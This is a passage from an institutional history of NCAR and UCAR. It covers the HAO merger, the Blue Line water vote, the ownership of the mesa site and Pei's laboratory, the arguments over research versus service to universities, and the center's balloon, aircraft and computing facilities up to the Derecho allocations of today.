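HAO also soon became part of the university's teaching. The university created a graduate Department of Astro-Geophysics in 1956 with Roberts as its proposed head, and staff from HAO and the Bureau of Standards taught its courses. By 1960 the department had about twenty students. On 8 October that year, two days before UCAR's executive committee chose the mesa, HAO and the department dedicated a shared building on the campus. Private donors had provided most of the $280,000 for it, but the university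 held the title.

### How UCAR became a Colorado corporation

HAO had 58 employees when the merger talks began, 14 of them scientists with doctorates. Absorbing it would give UCAR an active research program with several sources of funding. Some HAO staff feared that astronomy would disappear into a larger weather laboratory, but the promise of a separate division reassured most of them.

HAO was the smaller partner, but the lawyers proposed to keep its corporation and dissolve UCAR's. John Hart, who was both an HAO trustee and UCAR's legal counsel in Colorado, presented the plan in April 1961. HAO would adopt UCAR's name, articles and bylaws. The original UCAR in Delaware would then transfer its assets to the renamed corporation and dissolve.

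This was easier than moving HAO's property to Delaware, because HAO held contracts with many organizations, and each would have had to approve a transfer, while UCAR needed only NSF's consent. HAO's trustees also might not have had the right to give away the donations they held. HAO was already tax-exempt, which UCAR was not. UCAR had also always intended to reincorporate in the state where it built the center.

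UCAR's trustees put the plan aside in April and appointed a committee to examine it. Hart and UCAR's other lawyer, Roy Wilkinson, still thought in July that it was the best method. HAO's trustees changed their articles and bylaws on 17 November. UCAR's members approved the transfer on 13 December, and it was to take effect at the end of the year. Since then, UCAR has legally been the corporation that Harvard and the University of Colorado founded in 1946 to study the sun.

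Under the merger, the University of Colorado gave up its right to nominate HAO's trustees. UCAR's trustees thought the university's other ties to HAO would also have to end eventually, in keeping with their policy toward individual universities. The regents regretted the loss but believed the gain to the state would outweigh it.

The merger ended the university's control of HAO, but the center still relied on the university for space. Roberts ran UCAR's first business office from the HAO building. In June 1961 the center moved some staff into the university's armory and arranged to lease 20,000 square feet in a research building the university was putting up.

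### The Blue Line vote

The mesa had no city water, and Boulder's charter prohibited the city from supplying any. In July 1959 voters had approved the "Blue Line," a boundary along the foothills above which the city could not provide water. Near the mesa, the line followed the 5,750-foot contour.

Two University of Colorado professors, the mathematician Robert McKelvey and the physicist Albert Bartlett, had led the campaign for this rule because houses were spreading up the foothills. Bartlett (2010) recalled in *How We Got Here, in Part* that they wanted the rule in the charter so that the city council could not change it without another vote. Opponents argued that it denied landowners their property rights. Others pointed out that owners who found their own water could still build outside the city, where the council would have no control. The measure passed by 2,735 votes to 852.

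Developers had wanted to build houses on the mesa that became NCAR's site, and Bartlett thought the Blue Line might have saved it for the center. But he considered the rule a temporary defense and expected that the city would eventually have to own the foothills to protect them.

The center would put the mesa into public ownership, and Roberts could promise to leave much of it alone, which helps explain why people who had written the Blue Line rule accepted an exception to it so soon. Boulder Blue Line's *Al Bartlett's Legacy* reports that he wrote to PLAN-Boulder, a group founded by the Blue Line's supporters, that the western part of the site would stay in its natural state with free public access. PLAN-Boulder and other groups then agreed to the exception.

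The NCAR Archives' *Preserving the Natural Landscape* notes that the center could in theory have looked for water elsewhere. Because it asked the voters, it also had to win public support for the building. Conservationists, the Chamber of Commerce and the League of Women Voters all backed the amendment, as did an advertisement in the *Boulder Daily Camera*. Voters approved it on 31 January 1961 by more than three and a half to one.

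Roughly one voter in five opposed the exception, but neither the center's archives nor accounts by PLAN-Boulder's supporters mention an organized campaign against it. Both sources come from the winning side, so they may have left one out. The property-rights argument of 1959 would have been less persuasive this time, since the exception would help the mesa's owners to sell.

The amendment kept the mesa closed to other builders by requiring that the land be "used to carry out the purposes and functions of" UCAR, NCAR or NSF, as quoted in Boulder Reporting Lab's *A 1961 Boulder rule could cut water to NCAR's Mesa Lab* (2026).

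### Who would own the mesa

The site covered 565 acres in five private parcels, and the flat top made up only 28 of those acres. In the spring of 1961 the Colorado legislature voted $250,000 to acquire it, or about $440 an acre.

UCAR's trustees wanted to own the land, but NSF insisted on holding full title. Its officials said it would otherwise be far harder to get money for the center, especially for construction. They offered to consider granting UCAR part of the site if it showed a legitimate need, for example if private donors paid for a project outside the NSF contract. They also assured UCAR that no other government agency could take over or use the land.

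NSF had a practical reason for wanting to own the site, since Congress might well hesitate to pay for a large laboratory on a private corporation's land. But UCAR would then manage a laboratory on land its funder owned.

The state added some protection with a reverter clause, which would return the mesa to Colorado if anyone used it for purposes other than atmospheric research by UCAR and NCAR. NSF could own the land but could not freely put it to another use. That restriction has mattered again since January 2026, when NSF invited proposals for new owners. The clause did not give UCAR title to the land or oblige NSF to keep paying for research there.

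### Pei's laboratory

Seven of UCAR's universities had architecture schools, and their deans drew up a list of six firms in May 1961. Roberts and his staff investigated all six and recommended I. M. Pei. The deans agreed unanimously in July.

Pei designed five-story towers of laboratories and offices around a terrace, instead of the low, spreading building in the Blue Book. A lower central building held the library, cafeteria and meeting rooms, where people from different groups could meet. The machine shops and computers were in the basement. At the top of the towers he put small glass-fronted rooms called crow's nests, which Docomomo US's *NCAR* describes as a respite from the demands of research.

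Construction began in 1964, and the center dedicated the building in 1967. Crease's *Lab architecture* reports the historian Stuart Leslie's findings on how well the design worked. Few scientists used the crow's nests, which they could reach only by small spiral stairs, and the courtyard that Pei had expected to be busy was mostly empty. The building suited small teams working independently, but atmospheric scientists were soon working on large projects that depended on big computers and colleagues elsewhere. The center added underground space for computers, and researchers found other places in the building to meet. Leslie judged the building a successful laboratory despite these faults.

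## Research institute or service to universities

UCAR had a director, a contract and a site before its members had settled how much of the center's work should be its own research. In March 1958 the University Committee debated whether to plan a facilities laboratory or a "think tank" modeled on the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where scholars choose their own problems and have no teaching duties. The committee also wondered whether one institution could be both. According to Hallgren, its members generally agreed that the institute should expand research rapidly, take on problems too large for the universities and provide a pool of meteorologists. Either kind of institution could have done these things, so the agreement did not settle the question.

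### Four ideas of the center

One possibility was a center that ran equipment for university scientists and did little research itself. Hallgren doesn't name anyone who argued for this in Madison. A group of presidential advisers under the statistician John Tukey came close to this view in 1963, when they concluded that the center could justify a very large computer only if outsiders shared it. The idea also appears in later descriptions of the center. *National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR)*, a profile published by CASC, an association of academic computing centers, gives facilities and services for universities as NSF's reason for founding it.

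The strongest argument for an equipment center was that the planners had documented the need for aircraft and computers better than any other. Such a center would also have hired few scientists away from university departments, and its own projects would not have competed with the universities' projects for flying time. But it is hard to design or improve research instruments without scientists who use them every day. In early 1964 a survey group of aircraft users recommended that the center start by flying planes for its own staff, then use that experience to build a service for the universities.

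Others wanted an independent research institute. Houghton, Byers, Kassander and Roberts leaned this way in their agreement of March 1960. The main argument for an institute was that it could bring the sciences together. Harriet Crowe, who joined the center as a secretary in 1960 and became a UCAR vice president, reread the corporation's early minutes before her interview with Droessler (*Interview with Harriet B. Crowe*, 1990). She found that the founders had argued that universities could hardly do truly interdisciplinary work because they appointed and judged scientists by department.

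Another objection, besides the worry about competition for scarce scientists, was that staff who chose their own research problems might choose ones that a university department could study just as well. The universities would then be running a competitor to their own departments.

The National Science Board had preferred a small office that planned and coordinated research and managed facilities. Such an office would have cost little and left scientists where they were. Coordination was also needed. A conference that the center held in July 1961 on weather research with rockets showed that the programs were very poorly coordinated and that the people who collected the data had little contact with the researchers who could best use it. However, an office with no research of its own and no grants to give would have had to rely on persuasion, and good scientists might not have wanted to work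 there.

In February 1958, the University Committee's working group already wanted both research and shared facilities, and it listed technical help and a meeting point for several disciplines among the institute's functions. The committee's Blue Book proposed a mixture of the two, and Roberts and his staff later adopted a mixture as well. The founding purposes that NCAR later published also include both. UCAR's account of the founding, however, describes a gradual shift to this mixture from an early emphasis on technology.

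The argument for combining a research institute with a service to universities was that the same planes, computers and engineers could serve everyone, and that the center's own scientists would soon notice if the equipment was poor. But the arrangement gave no rule for deciding who came first when there wasn't enough money or flying time. Money soon ran short. For fiscal 1965 the center asked for $13.6 million for operations, not counting a large computer, and received $7.8 million.

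### The ten-year plan

In the spring of 1961 the center's senior staff began a ten-year plan to guide its research, facilities, hiring and budgets. They finished it in November and gave the center five goals:

- To attack the fundamental problems of the atmosphere across disciplines, on a scale that matched their global importance.
- To provide facilities that no single university or research group could afford, or arrange for someone else to provide them.
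- To sponsor and assist the planning of research and facilities for the whole country.
- To offer more postdoctoral work through short appointments at the center.
- To encourage new and stronger forms of international cooperation.

The first goal was that of a research institute, the second that of an equipment center, and the third kept much of the National Science Board's coordinating office. The staff also estimated how likely scientists were to reach various research goals within given periods, and set out which work belonged to the center and what resources it would need. Most of the plan dealt with the center's own mission and its duties to other scientists, but Hallgren's summary includes no rule for dividing a limited budget between the two.

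The center could start research sooner than it could start most services. A scientist could begin work in borrowed rooms as soon as the center hired him. The staff already had a balloon facility under way, but they wrote that they had to learn more about scientists' needs before they could plan other national facilities effectively. They then planned carefully but slowly, asking groups of outside specialists to study those needs.

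### Three divisions

In 1962 the staff gave the research and service sides separate chiefs. They set up three parallel divisions, each under an associate director of the center:

- The Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, under Philip Thompson, who had come from the Air Force.
- HAO, which continued its research on the sun and the upper atmosphere under John Firor.
- Facilities and Administration, under Daniel Rex.

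The trustees approved this plan in October but asked for a committee to review it. The next year they separated facilities from administration. The new facilities division was responsible for three kinds of development work: support for the center's own scientists, national facilities, and new techniques and field equipment. It therefore had to serve both the center's staff and outside users. When their needs conflicted, the division's chief could take the matter to a committee of Roberts and the three associate directors, two of whom led research divisions.

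By the end of 1962 the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences had fourteen research programs and was at 40 percent of its planned strength. Most of its work was in atmospheric chemistry and the physics of weather. The center did not consider this a serious imbalance, because the programs had grown out of the interests of the scientists it had hired. Building programs around those interests was a good way to attract able people, but it was unlikely to produce the coordinated research on large problems promised in the ten-year plan. By 1964 the laboratory had begun to concentrate on the circulation of the whole atmosphere, the physics of clouds, and the trace gases and particles in the air.

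Roberts also wanted the center to work on practical uses of atmospheric science, although the Blue Book had limited it to basic research. In April 1965 the trustees let him appoint an associate director for applications. He and his associate directors proposed a division where scientists on short appointments would study problems such as air pollution and deliberate or accidental changes in climate. The scientists the universities had chosen to review the center liked the general idea but preferred temporary projects within the existing organization. The center ended up with a small applications program in the facilities division, by then renamed the Facilities Laboratory, and closed the program in 1969.

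### The review procedure of 1965

Crowe found that Houghton was asking for a way to evaluate the center's programs by October 1960, a few months after it opened. At first, temporary committees of trustees received the reviews. The center's program leaders reported on their own progress each year, and outside scientists reviewed HAO and different parts of the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences separately.

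The Council of Members took over this work in late 1964. It appointed six scientists to what became its Evaluation and Goals Committee, with Robert Fleagle of the University of Washington as acting chairman. The committee decided to start with the center's research and then turn to its goals, facilities and educational work. In March 1965 the council approved its procedure for reviewing the research:

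1. Each year the director would give the committee a list of the center's research, grouped around coherent scientific objectives.
2. The committee would choose a third of the programs for full review, and their scientists would describe and justify their plans as if they were applying to NSF for a grant.
3. The remaining programs would submit brief summaries.
4. NSF would send the full proposals to anonymous reviewers in the normal way.
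5. The committee would combine these reviews with its own reading of the center's publications and its talks with staff, discuss its conclusions with the director, and report to the council.

The committee endorsed Roberts's plans for an internal review but wanted an independent one as well. It also wanted to be able to recruit members from institutions outside UCAR, and it urged the center to look for scientific leaders anywhere, including outside the universities.

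The procedure answered the obvious complaint that professors had to persuade anonymous colleagues that their projects deserved money, while scientists at the center were paid from its general budget. The center's staff would now face the same critics, but Hallgren describes no rule that a program with bad reviews would lose its funds.

Anonymous reviewers could judge whether a project was good science, but were less able to judge whether it needed a national center. They could approve a sound proposal from one chemist with a small laboratory even if a university could have done the work equally well. The committee had to decide for itself whether a project needed a national center, and did so the following year.

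### The appraisal of March 1966

The committee presented its appraisal to the council in March 1966, after reviewing part of the research program and all the facilities. It made five main recommendations:

- The center should develop strong scientific leadership on a few crucial problems.
- It should find an orderly way to replace a substantial part of its research staff continually, and consider introducing ranks.
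- It should make vigorous research on the physics and chemistry of the upper atmosphere a high priority.
- NSF should divide the cost of the balloon facility between its physics and atmospheric science sections.
- When planning facilities, the center should give special weight to group projects that served its own major research goals.

The recommendation on staff turnover partly revived the University Committee's original preference for temporary scientists. The proposal for the balloon facility was probably made because its users included physicists and astronomers, who also sent instruments up on balloons.

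Two policy statements caused more argument. The committee wrote that the center's main objective should be "major research achievements on the crucial scientific problems" of the atmosphere, and that the facilities division's main responsibility was to support the center's own scientists in this work.

Roberts and several councilors objected that this was a change of emphasis, if not of policy. As they understood the original plan, the center would raise the standard of atmospheric research everywhere and respond to the universities' needs, rather than concentrate on its own research. The committee's members answered that the center would help the universities most efficiently by setting high standards and bringing university scientists into joint programs. They added that the center had been slow to develop programs beyond the capacity of a single university.

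The two sides had taken unexpected positions. The six scientists appointed to the committee all came from universities that had planned the center, and their departments used or might use its equipment, yet they wanted the center to put its own scientists first. Roberts defended service to the universities, although six years earlier he had agreed with UCAR's leaders that the center should be more than a convenience for the universities.

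The record supports the committee on research. The ten-year plan began with a broad attack on fundamental problems, and the University Committee had wanted the institute to emphasize work that individual departments could not do. Roberts's side could point out that the same committee had told the institute to organize its activities to support and strengthen university programs. But strong research at the center was compatible with this, provided university scientists could take part.

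Roberts and the councilors had the better case on facilities. The ten-year plan promised facilities for the whole scientific community, and the University Committee had promised outsiders equal access. If the center's scientists had first claim on the planes and computers, a professor with a good project could lose his place to a weaker project from Boulder. The founders had used the universities' need for equipment to justify the center, so giving its own scientists priority would have conflicted with one of their reasons for creating it.

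The charge of slowness was serious, but some of the delay was not the center's fault. Its first really large computer was due in the summer of 1965 but was not fully installed until May 1966, two months after the appraisal. The staff were still in temporary quarters. Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington had begun the center's computer model of the global atmosphere only in 1964. But lack of equipment doesn't explain why so many of the early programs followed individual scientists' interests. Roberts could have asked new recruits to join a few large projects from the start, though that might have made recruiting harder.

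The council accepted the report and sent it to the trustees. In April the trustees referred its sections to their own committees and the center's staff, which kept the recommendations under consideration without deciding between the two views.

### Larger projects and further reviews

The center moved toward larger projects. From February to April 1967 it managed the Line Islands Experiment, in which scientists observed the air over the equatorial Pacific from the ground, from aircraft and by satellite. The experiment helped prepare for the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international effort to observe and model the circulation of the whole atmosphere. Also in 1967, the Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences created departments for atmospheric dynamics and for chemistry and cloud physics to help it develop major joint objectives. These steps fitted the committee's advice, but planning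 for the international program had begun before the appraisal. The committee may therefore have encouraged a change that was already under way.

In 1967 Roberts proposed separating his two posts, telling UCAR's members that he could not give the center the scientific leadership it needed if he kept both. A search committee drew up a list of acceptable candidates but could not agree on one. Roberts chose Firor from the list, and the trustees appointed him director in May 1968.

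Later reviewers gave the center's service side mixed advice. In October 1968 the Evaluation and Goals Committee recommended that the Facilities Laboratory develop measuring systems only when scientists asked for them. It also wanted the center to contribute scientific ability to the global program more than logistics. A year later, after reviewing the whole Facilities Laboratory, a partly new committee called its operations and logistics excellent but said it put too little emphasis on research and development. It also found that the laboratory planned poorly for the long term and made poor use of its outside advisers. The laboratory could have followed both sets of advice by doing more development at scientists' request, but its chief could reasonably have wondered how much initiative the reviewers wanted.

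In May 1969 Roberts proposed a "Blue Book II" to set out the center's aims for the next ten years, including the proper mission of the Facilities Laboratory. He wanted the center's staff to lead the writing, with full scrutiny by UCAR and other scientists. That September NSF asked the center to manage the National Hail Research Experiment, in which several universities and state institutions would study severe storms and look for a practical way to suppress damaging hail. No single department could have run the experiment, so it met the test that the committee had set in 1966, but it also took the center well beyond basic research.

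### The Joint Evaluation Committee

By the early 1970s, concern about the center's management was serious enough that UCAR, which managed the center, and NSF, which funded it, convened a Joint Evaluation Committee. The review was therefore only partly external, but the NCAR Archives' *Joint Evaluation Committee (JEC), 1970-1974* quotes a description of the committee's report as having "severely criticized many aspects of NCAR's attitudes, management and organization" and records that the committee required an immediate response.

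The committee reported in November 1972. According to the NCAR Archives' *Joint Evaluation Committee, 1972-1974*, UCAR's trustees sent their reply to NSF and the member universities in May 1973, received a separate review of HAO in October, and completed a final report in January 1974.

Crowe recalled the committee asking whether the center was going in the right direction, whether its staff and work were good enough, how it compared with the universities, and whether it still met their needs. These questions covered both research and service. Earl Droessler, her interviewer and a former UCAR trustee, remembered that the committee first examined the quality and quantity of the center's scientific output, then the management of the center, the trustees and the corporation.

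The review led to large changes in personnel and procedure. Every employee, from file clerks to senior scientists, had a performance review. The center adopted a more rigorous system for appointing scientists and reorganized its divisions. Crowe and Droessler both connected the review with Roberts's departure as president of UCAR. In an October press release, UCAR (1973) described his departure as a retirement he had announced several months earlier, and did not mention the evaluation. The two accounts are compatible, because he could have announced his retirement soon after the trustees replied in May.

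Roberts's successor was Francis Bretherton, a Johns Hopkins professor who studied the dynamics of the atmosphere and oceans. Thomas Malone, by then the trustees' chairman, said in the release that Bretherton would bring "strong scientific leadership," which the 1966 committee had also asked for. According to Droessler, Bretherton also became director of the center, reuniting the two posts that Roberts had separated.

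Crowe did not think the review had changed the center's fundamental direction. In her view, UCAR drew back for a while from new ventures that Roberts had promoted, including a larger role in education, which some people saw as the universities' job. She was speaking seventeen years later as a UCAR officer, so she may have wanted to stress continuity. But her account fits the changes she described, because stricter appointments and performance reviews could improve the research without settling whether the center's scientists or outside users should come first.

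Bretherton later suggested that UCAR also serve the universities by managing cooperative university projects outside the center. The center could take part in these projects on much the same footing as a university. His successor as president, Robert White, developed the idea. By 1990 UCAR was managing about $80 million of programs, and Crowe estimated the center's share at $50 million to $60 million. UCAR could now take on new work for the universities without making it part of the center's mission. Crowe still described a constant tension between running the center and running it on the universities' behalf.

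## Shared balloons, aircraft and computers

By the end of 1964, NCAR was running a balloon station, an aircraft and a computer for outside scientists as well as its own staff. It had called these "national facilities" until that March, when UCAR's executive committee renamed them "joint-use facilities". Before NCAR could offer each one, somebody had to show that enough scientists needed it and then decide who could use it.

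The center adopted a procedure for this in 1963, which Hallgren describes. It had three main steps:

1. A survey group of outside specialists determined how much the country needed a facility and what part, if any, the center should play in providing it.
2. UCAR's trustees, usually through their executive committee, decided whether to go ahead.
3. Once the facility existed, an advisory panel, also made up of outside specialists, gave advice on scientific questions and policy, including how to judge requests from users.

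The survey was a useful check, because the center stood to gain staff and money from every new facility, so it could not judge impartially whether one was needed. But only the aircraft facility went through all three steps in order. The center had started its balloon program before it had survey groups, and it had planned its computer for its own staff.

In the fall of 1963 a survey group of seven specialists under Hans Panofsky of Penn State began to study whether scientists needed a shared facility for research on small-scale weather, from gusts near the ground to single storms. The group reported in March 1964 that the country should have one, but did not say what the center's role should be. In its report on its programs that year, the center suggested a narrower task for itself, working on small-scale problems in its own research and developing instruments that the field badly needed.

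### A balloon station in Texas

A large plastic balloon filled with helium can hold a telescope above most of the atmosphere for several hours. The crew cannot steer it, so they have to launch when the winds are right, follow it by plane, and recover the instruments after they parachute down.

According to StratoCat, a website on the history of scientific ballooning, six American groups flew such balloons in the late 1950s: the Navy, the Air Force and four companies. Only about half the balloons were reliable, and no organization was responsible for helping scientists use them. In December 1960 Roberts called a meeting of users from government and universities, who asked the center to set up a balloon engineering group and a panel of scientists to advise it. Vincent Lally took charge of the engineers in June 1961, and the panel first met that October under Verner Suomi of the University of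 Wisconsin. It recommended a permanent launching station.

The engineers and the Weather Bureau studied where balloons would drift and land, how strong the winds were near the ground, and how often clouds covered the sky. The results pointed to an area of eastern Texas and the neighboring parts of Arkansas and Louisiana. The center wanted a site there that was away from air routes but close to an airfield and a town. It also wanted cooperative local officials and flight paths that would let a plane follow a balloon for half a day.

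The first choice for a launching site was Hope, Arkansas. Martin Schwarzschild, a Princeton astronomer on the panel, had already made a test flight there for Stratoscope, his balloon-borne telescope, and wanted to use the site again. The Federal Aviation Administration refused because there was too much air traffic. It accepted Palestine, Texas, which the panel endorsed in March 1962. The center believed that Palestine had a better year-round combination of weather and flight paths than any other launching site in the country, a claim that Physics Today's *Balloons* (1962) repeated. The center had better grounds for choosing Palestine than for choosing Boulder, because for Palestine it compared sites across a whole region and an outside agency could reject them.

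The first balloon went up from Palestine on 12 December 1962, in a test for Schwarzschild's second telescope, and full-scale operation began in August 1963. StratoCat lists 25 flights from Palestine that year, about half of them successful.

In 1964, its first full year, the station launched 83 flights, 68 for science and 15 to develop or test balloons. About 71 percent of the scientific flights succeeded. In March, HAO used the station to launch a coronagraph, which took 118 photographs of the sun's corona from 100,000 feet, almost nine times the elevation of HAO's mountain station at Climax.

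### Who should run the station

Raven Industries, one of the balloon companies, first ran the station under contract. At the end of 1963 the center had 17 employees there, Raven had 12 and the Weather Bureau had two. In 1964 NSF decided companies would have to bid for the contract every year. The center's staff thought they could never build an experienced crew if the operator might change each year, so they decided to run the station themselves. The advisory panel agreed.

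The private balloon contractors objected strongly because they stood to lose the work to a government-funded laboratory. By the summer of 1965 the center had accepted a compromise under which companies would bid every two years, and Winzen Research of Minneapolis won the contract that fall. When the contract ended in October 1967, the center took over the station after all and kept Winzen only to provide two light planes, with their pilots and hangar.

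The success rate of scientific flights rose from 68 percent to 84 percent between 1965 and 1970. A permanent crew may have helped, but the rate had begun to rise before the center took over, and the engineers were also improving the electronics, launching equipment and balloon material.

The center's staff were right that a balloon station depends on an experienced crew, since no school taught the necessary skills, but the station later changed operators without losing that crew. NASA replaced NSF as the station's sponsor in 1982, according to NASA's *History*, or in 1983, according to StratoCat. By then many of the users were physicists and astronomers rather than atmospheric scientists. UCAR continued to run the station until NASA put the contract out to competition and New Mexico State University won it in 1987. The university's laboratory hired all the operating staff and most of the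 engineers, and within weeks the crew left to launch balloons in Australia.

### Aircraft and the leasing ban

The center began its work on aircraft by surveying scientists' needs, first in a preliminary survey with the Weather Bureau in the fall of 1962. The following summer it appointed a survey group of eight, which elected Robert Ragotzkie of the University of Wisconsin as chairman. The group asked what kinds of aircraft atmospheric scientists needed but could not get, which needs were most urgent, and how best to meet them.

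In early 1964 the group recommended that the country have a shared aircraft facility and that the center run it. It said the center should also advise scientists and train them in making observations from the air. The executive committee approved the facility in March.

An advisory panel of seven then recommended how the center should judge requests from outside scientists. Three of its members, including Ragotzkie and the chairman, Roscoe Braham of the University of Chicago, had served in the survey group. They knew the subject but were also advising on a facility they had just asked for.

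The center could not buy a plane immediately because NSF could spend its contract money on aircraft only if Congress specifically allowed it in the law that provided the money. So the staff arranged to lease a twin-engine Beech Queen Air 80 from a company that had fitted it with antennas, amplifiers and recorders. In May 1964 the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending for Congress, ruled that the restriction applied to leasing too. The ruling surprised both NSF and the center, and NSF had to refuse the lease.

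The ruling also threatened the balloon flights. Raven supplied the planes that followed the balloons from Palestine, and NSF had to ask the center to cancel that contract too. Balloon flights were unsafe without the planes, so the center would have had to stop them all.

NSF paid UCAR a fee for managing the center. In 1962 Paul Scherer of NSF suggested that UCAR save part of the fee as working capital and use another part as "venture money" for imaginative projects that could not wait. In January 1963 the executive committee created the Venture Fund and let Roberts spend up to $20,000 on activities outside the center's normal programs that might benefit atmospheric science. UCAR first used the fund to help create a visiting appointment in honor of Carl-Gustaf Rossby.

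In 1964 Roberts, with the agreement of UCAR's chairman, Horace Byers, committed $28,587 from the fund to lease the Queen Air for four months. This was more than the original limit, and the executive committee approved it afterward, in July. The committee also decided to restore the fund to $40,000 every year and told Roberts to take all reasonable steps to support the balloon station.

The fee had come from NSF, but UCAR could evidently spend it without the restrictions on contract money. A laboratory inside a government department would probably have had no such fund and would have had to wait for Congress to provide the money. The arrangement worked because the plane was cheap, and UCAR could not have rented a large aircraft this way for long.

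The problem returned in 1965. Congress now allowed the center to lease two aircraft, but the center expected outside scientists and its own staff to keep two Queen Airs fully occupied, and it still needed a third plane to follow the balloons. UCAR paid for that plane from its own unallocated money.

### A larger fleet and a lost plane

By 1966 the center had three Queen Airs. It based its aircraft at a regional airport eleven miles southeast of Boulder, according to UCAR's *The Nineteen Sixties*. The center had hoped to get a jet that summer but could not afford one. The fleet was still far smaller than the universities had planned in 1959.

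In 1967 the center arranged to buy a Sabreliner jet and a Beechcraft 99 turboprop in installments. The House removed the authority for this from NSF's budget. The Senate authorized the center to buy both planes outright because that would cost the government less in the long run, and its version became law. NSF provided $2.075 million. The center took delivery of the jet in October 1968, but in place of the Beechcraft it used a surplus DeHavilland Buffalo that NSF had obtained from NASA. The Buffalo was too tall for any hangar at the airport, so NSF also had to pay for a new one.

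On 23 October 1968 one of the Queen Airs disappeared over Lake Superior during a routine research flight for the University of Wisconsin. The pilot, Robert Carew, the copilot, Gordon Jones, and a Wisconsin scientist, V. Krishna Menon, were lost with it. Searchers found no wreckage on the lake bottom the following summer, and investigators never established the cause. By that summer the center had a replacement flying, whereas a department with only one plane might have had to give up research flights.

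In 1966 the center began an eight-week summer course to teach graduate students what they could and could not measure from an aircraft. Its computing staff started a similar course that summer. These courses made the equipment useful to students whose professors had never worked with it.

### The computer and Tukey's condition

At first the center's scientists used computers at the National Bureau of Standards and the University of Colorado, according to the NCAR Archives' *Control Data 3600 Computer System Reference Model*. In April 1962 two members of the center's staff and Sidney Fernbach of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory recommended buying a Control Data 6600 for $6.75 million.

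The 6600 did not exist yet, but its designers expected it to be much faster than anything available. The report estimated that it would run five times as fast as IBM's Stretch at two-thirds the cost, and ten times as fast as Remington Rand's LARC for about the same price. The center would probably get the second or third one made. A committee of trustees reached the same conclusion, although it was clear from the start that NSF would struggle to fit $7 million or $8 million into one contract year.

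NSF initially thought it might pay for the computer in fiscal 1965, but it repeatedly removed the item from the center's budget requests. In April 1963 the trustees approved a request for $11.3 million for the computer, far more than the price they had been given a year earlier, but that request also failed. That fall the request came before John Tukey's White House group, the atmospheric sciences subcommittee of the President's Science Advisory Committee.

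The subcommittee found that the center did not yet have enough computing expertise, or enough research that relied heavily on computing, to justify such a machine without outside users.

This was a reasonable judgment about the center's staff, who had not yet begun their computer model of the global atmosphere. It was less clear that outsiders would fill the remaining hours, because no survey group had measured their demand. The University Committee's evidence of a shortage of computer time was four years old. If other laboratories had more experience with computers, the government could have put the shared machine in one of them instead. But the center needed the computer for its own plans and accepted the condition.

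### From the 3600 to the 6600

The center leased a smaller machine, the Control Data 3600, and installed it in November 1963. The executive committee made computing a shared facility the following March. The manufacturer's operating software would not be ready in time, so the center's programmers wrote enough of their own to run the machine. By the end of 1964 the computer's use had risen from 50 hours a month to more than 300, and the staff had run about 19,000 jobs, according to NCAR's *CDC 3600 supercomputer*. These figures show that demand for a large computer grew quickly, but they do not separate outside users from the center's staff, so they cannot show whether Tukey's condition was being met.

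The center got its larger computer because Control Data announced in the spring of 1964 that it would sharply reduce its rents from July. Roberts quickly signed a contract to lease a 6600 in 1965, on condition that UCAR and NSF approved and the money was available. The computing facility's new advisory panel approved the machine in August 1964, and UCAR's board approved the lease in October. All six panel members worked outside the center, but one, Aksel Wiin-Nielsen of the University of Michigan, had helped write the 1962 recommendation.

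Control Data was developing two operating systems for the 6600, but neither could run more than one of the center's ten test programs. The programmers again wrote their own system, testing it on the 3600 with a program that simulated the new machine. NCAR's *CDC 6600* gives the delivery date as late December 1965, several months behind schedule, and Hallgren writes that installation ended in May 1966. The staff moved the machine to the new laboratory on the mesa in December 1966.

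A shared center needed only one group of programmers to solve software problems that universities could have faced separately, and every user benefited. A comparison of purchase prices would not include this saving.

Early in 1967 Control Data announced that it would end its educational discount on rentals. The center's staff calculated that buying the 6600 would be cheaper than renting it for the next five years, and expected it to last at least ten years. The center bought it on 1 May for $2,671,880.50, of which NSF provided $2,465,000 in new money. The purchase price was about 40 percent of the price recommended in 1962, though the center had also paid rent on the machine before buying it. The 6600 ran until May 1977, ten years after the purchase.

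### Field equipment and the Treasury rule

In the fall of 1964 the center created another facility to lend out radar and measuring instruments and support scientists working in the field. It began as an internal service, but universities soon asked for help too. By September 1965 it had almost no spare capacity, and the staff proposed making it a joint-use facility with a formal way to set priorities. The executive committee agreed in January 1966, after UCAR's Evaluation and Goals Committee approved the change. No survey group had studied this facility either, but requests from universities are better evidence of demand than a survey of what scientists would like.

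The field observing facility had to obtain equipment that no scientist could buy for a single project, and to develop reliable standard instruments. Its staff also helped scientists plan field projects and borrow equipment from other agencies. In 1968 the facility supported an experiment in Barbados led by Florida State University, and the center's aircraft flew for the same project.

Outside scientists did not pay to use the center's facilities, but they were expected to pay for the supplies they used. The largest expense was for balloons and helium. By 1965 NSF had concluded that federal law required the center to send these payments to the Treasury. If the center bought a balloon for $10,000 and the user reimbursed it, the money went to the Treasury and the center's budget remained $10,000 short. Outside use of the balloon station therefore reduced the money available for everything else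 at the center.

At first, the center stopped buying supplies for users. Instead, it put scientists in touch with balloon makers and acted as an agent for the helium supplier. This was less efficient and wasted much of the balloon staff's knowledge. NSF planned to ask Congress to change the law, but UCAR could act sooner. In January 1966 its executive committee authorized a $100,000 revolving fund from the corporation's own money. UCAR would buy what a scientist needed, and the scientist would then repay the actual cost, including interest, into the fund for use on later purchases.

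The Venture Fund and the revolving fund were small compared with the center's budget, which was more than $10 million in fiscal 1966. But without them, the rules for federal money would have stopped or slowed services that NSF wanted the center to provide.

### How scientists get computing time now

The center's main computer is now Derecho, which it installed in 2023 at its supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming. According to ACCESS's *NSF NCAR's Derecho Expands Resources For Earth Science* (2025), more than 1,500 researchers use it each year. Derecho has 2,488 main computing units with 128 processor cores each, or about 318,000 cores. The center measures computing time in core-hours, each equal to one core running for one hour. A million core-hours is a little more than three hours of the whole machine.

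University scientists apply online, and eligible projects pay nothing. NCAR's *University allocations* sets out the main kinds of request:

| Request | Who can apply | Initial limit on Derecho | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Researchers with an NSF grant | No fixed limit | By a panel, twice a year |
| Small | Researchers with an NSF grant | 1 million core-hours | Usually within days |
| Exploratory | Graduate students, postdocs and new faculty whose project has no grant | 500,000 core-hours | Usually within days |
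| Classroom | College and university instructors | 500,000 core-hours | Usually within days |
| Data analysis | Researchers who need the center's data, whoever funds them | None; they use a separate system | Usually within days |

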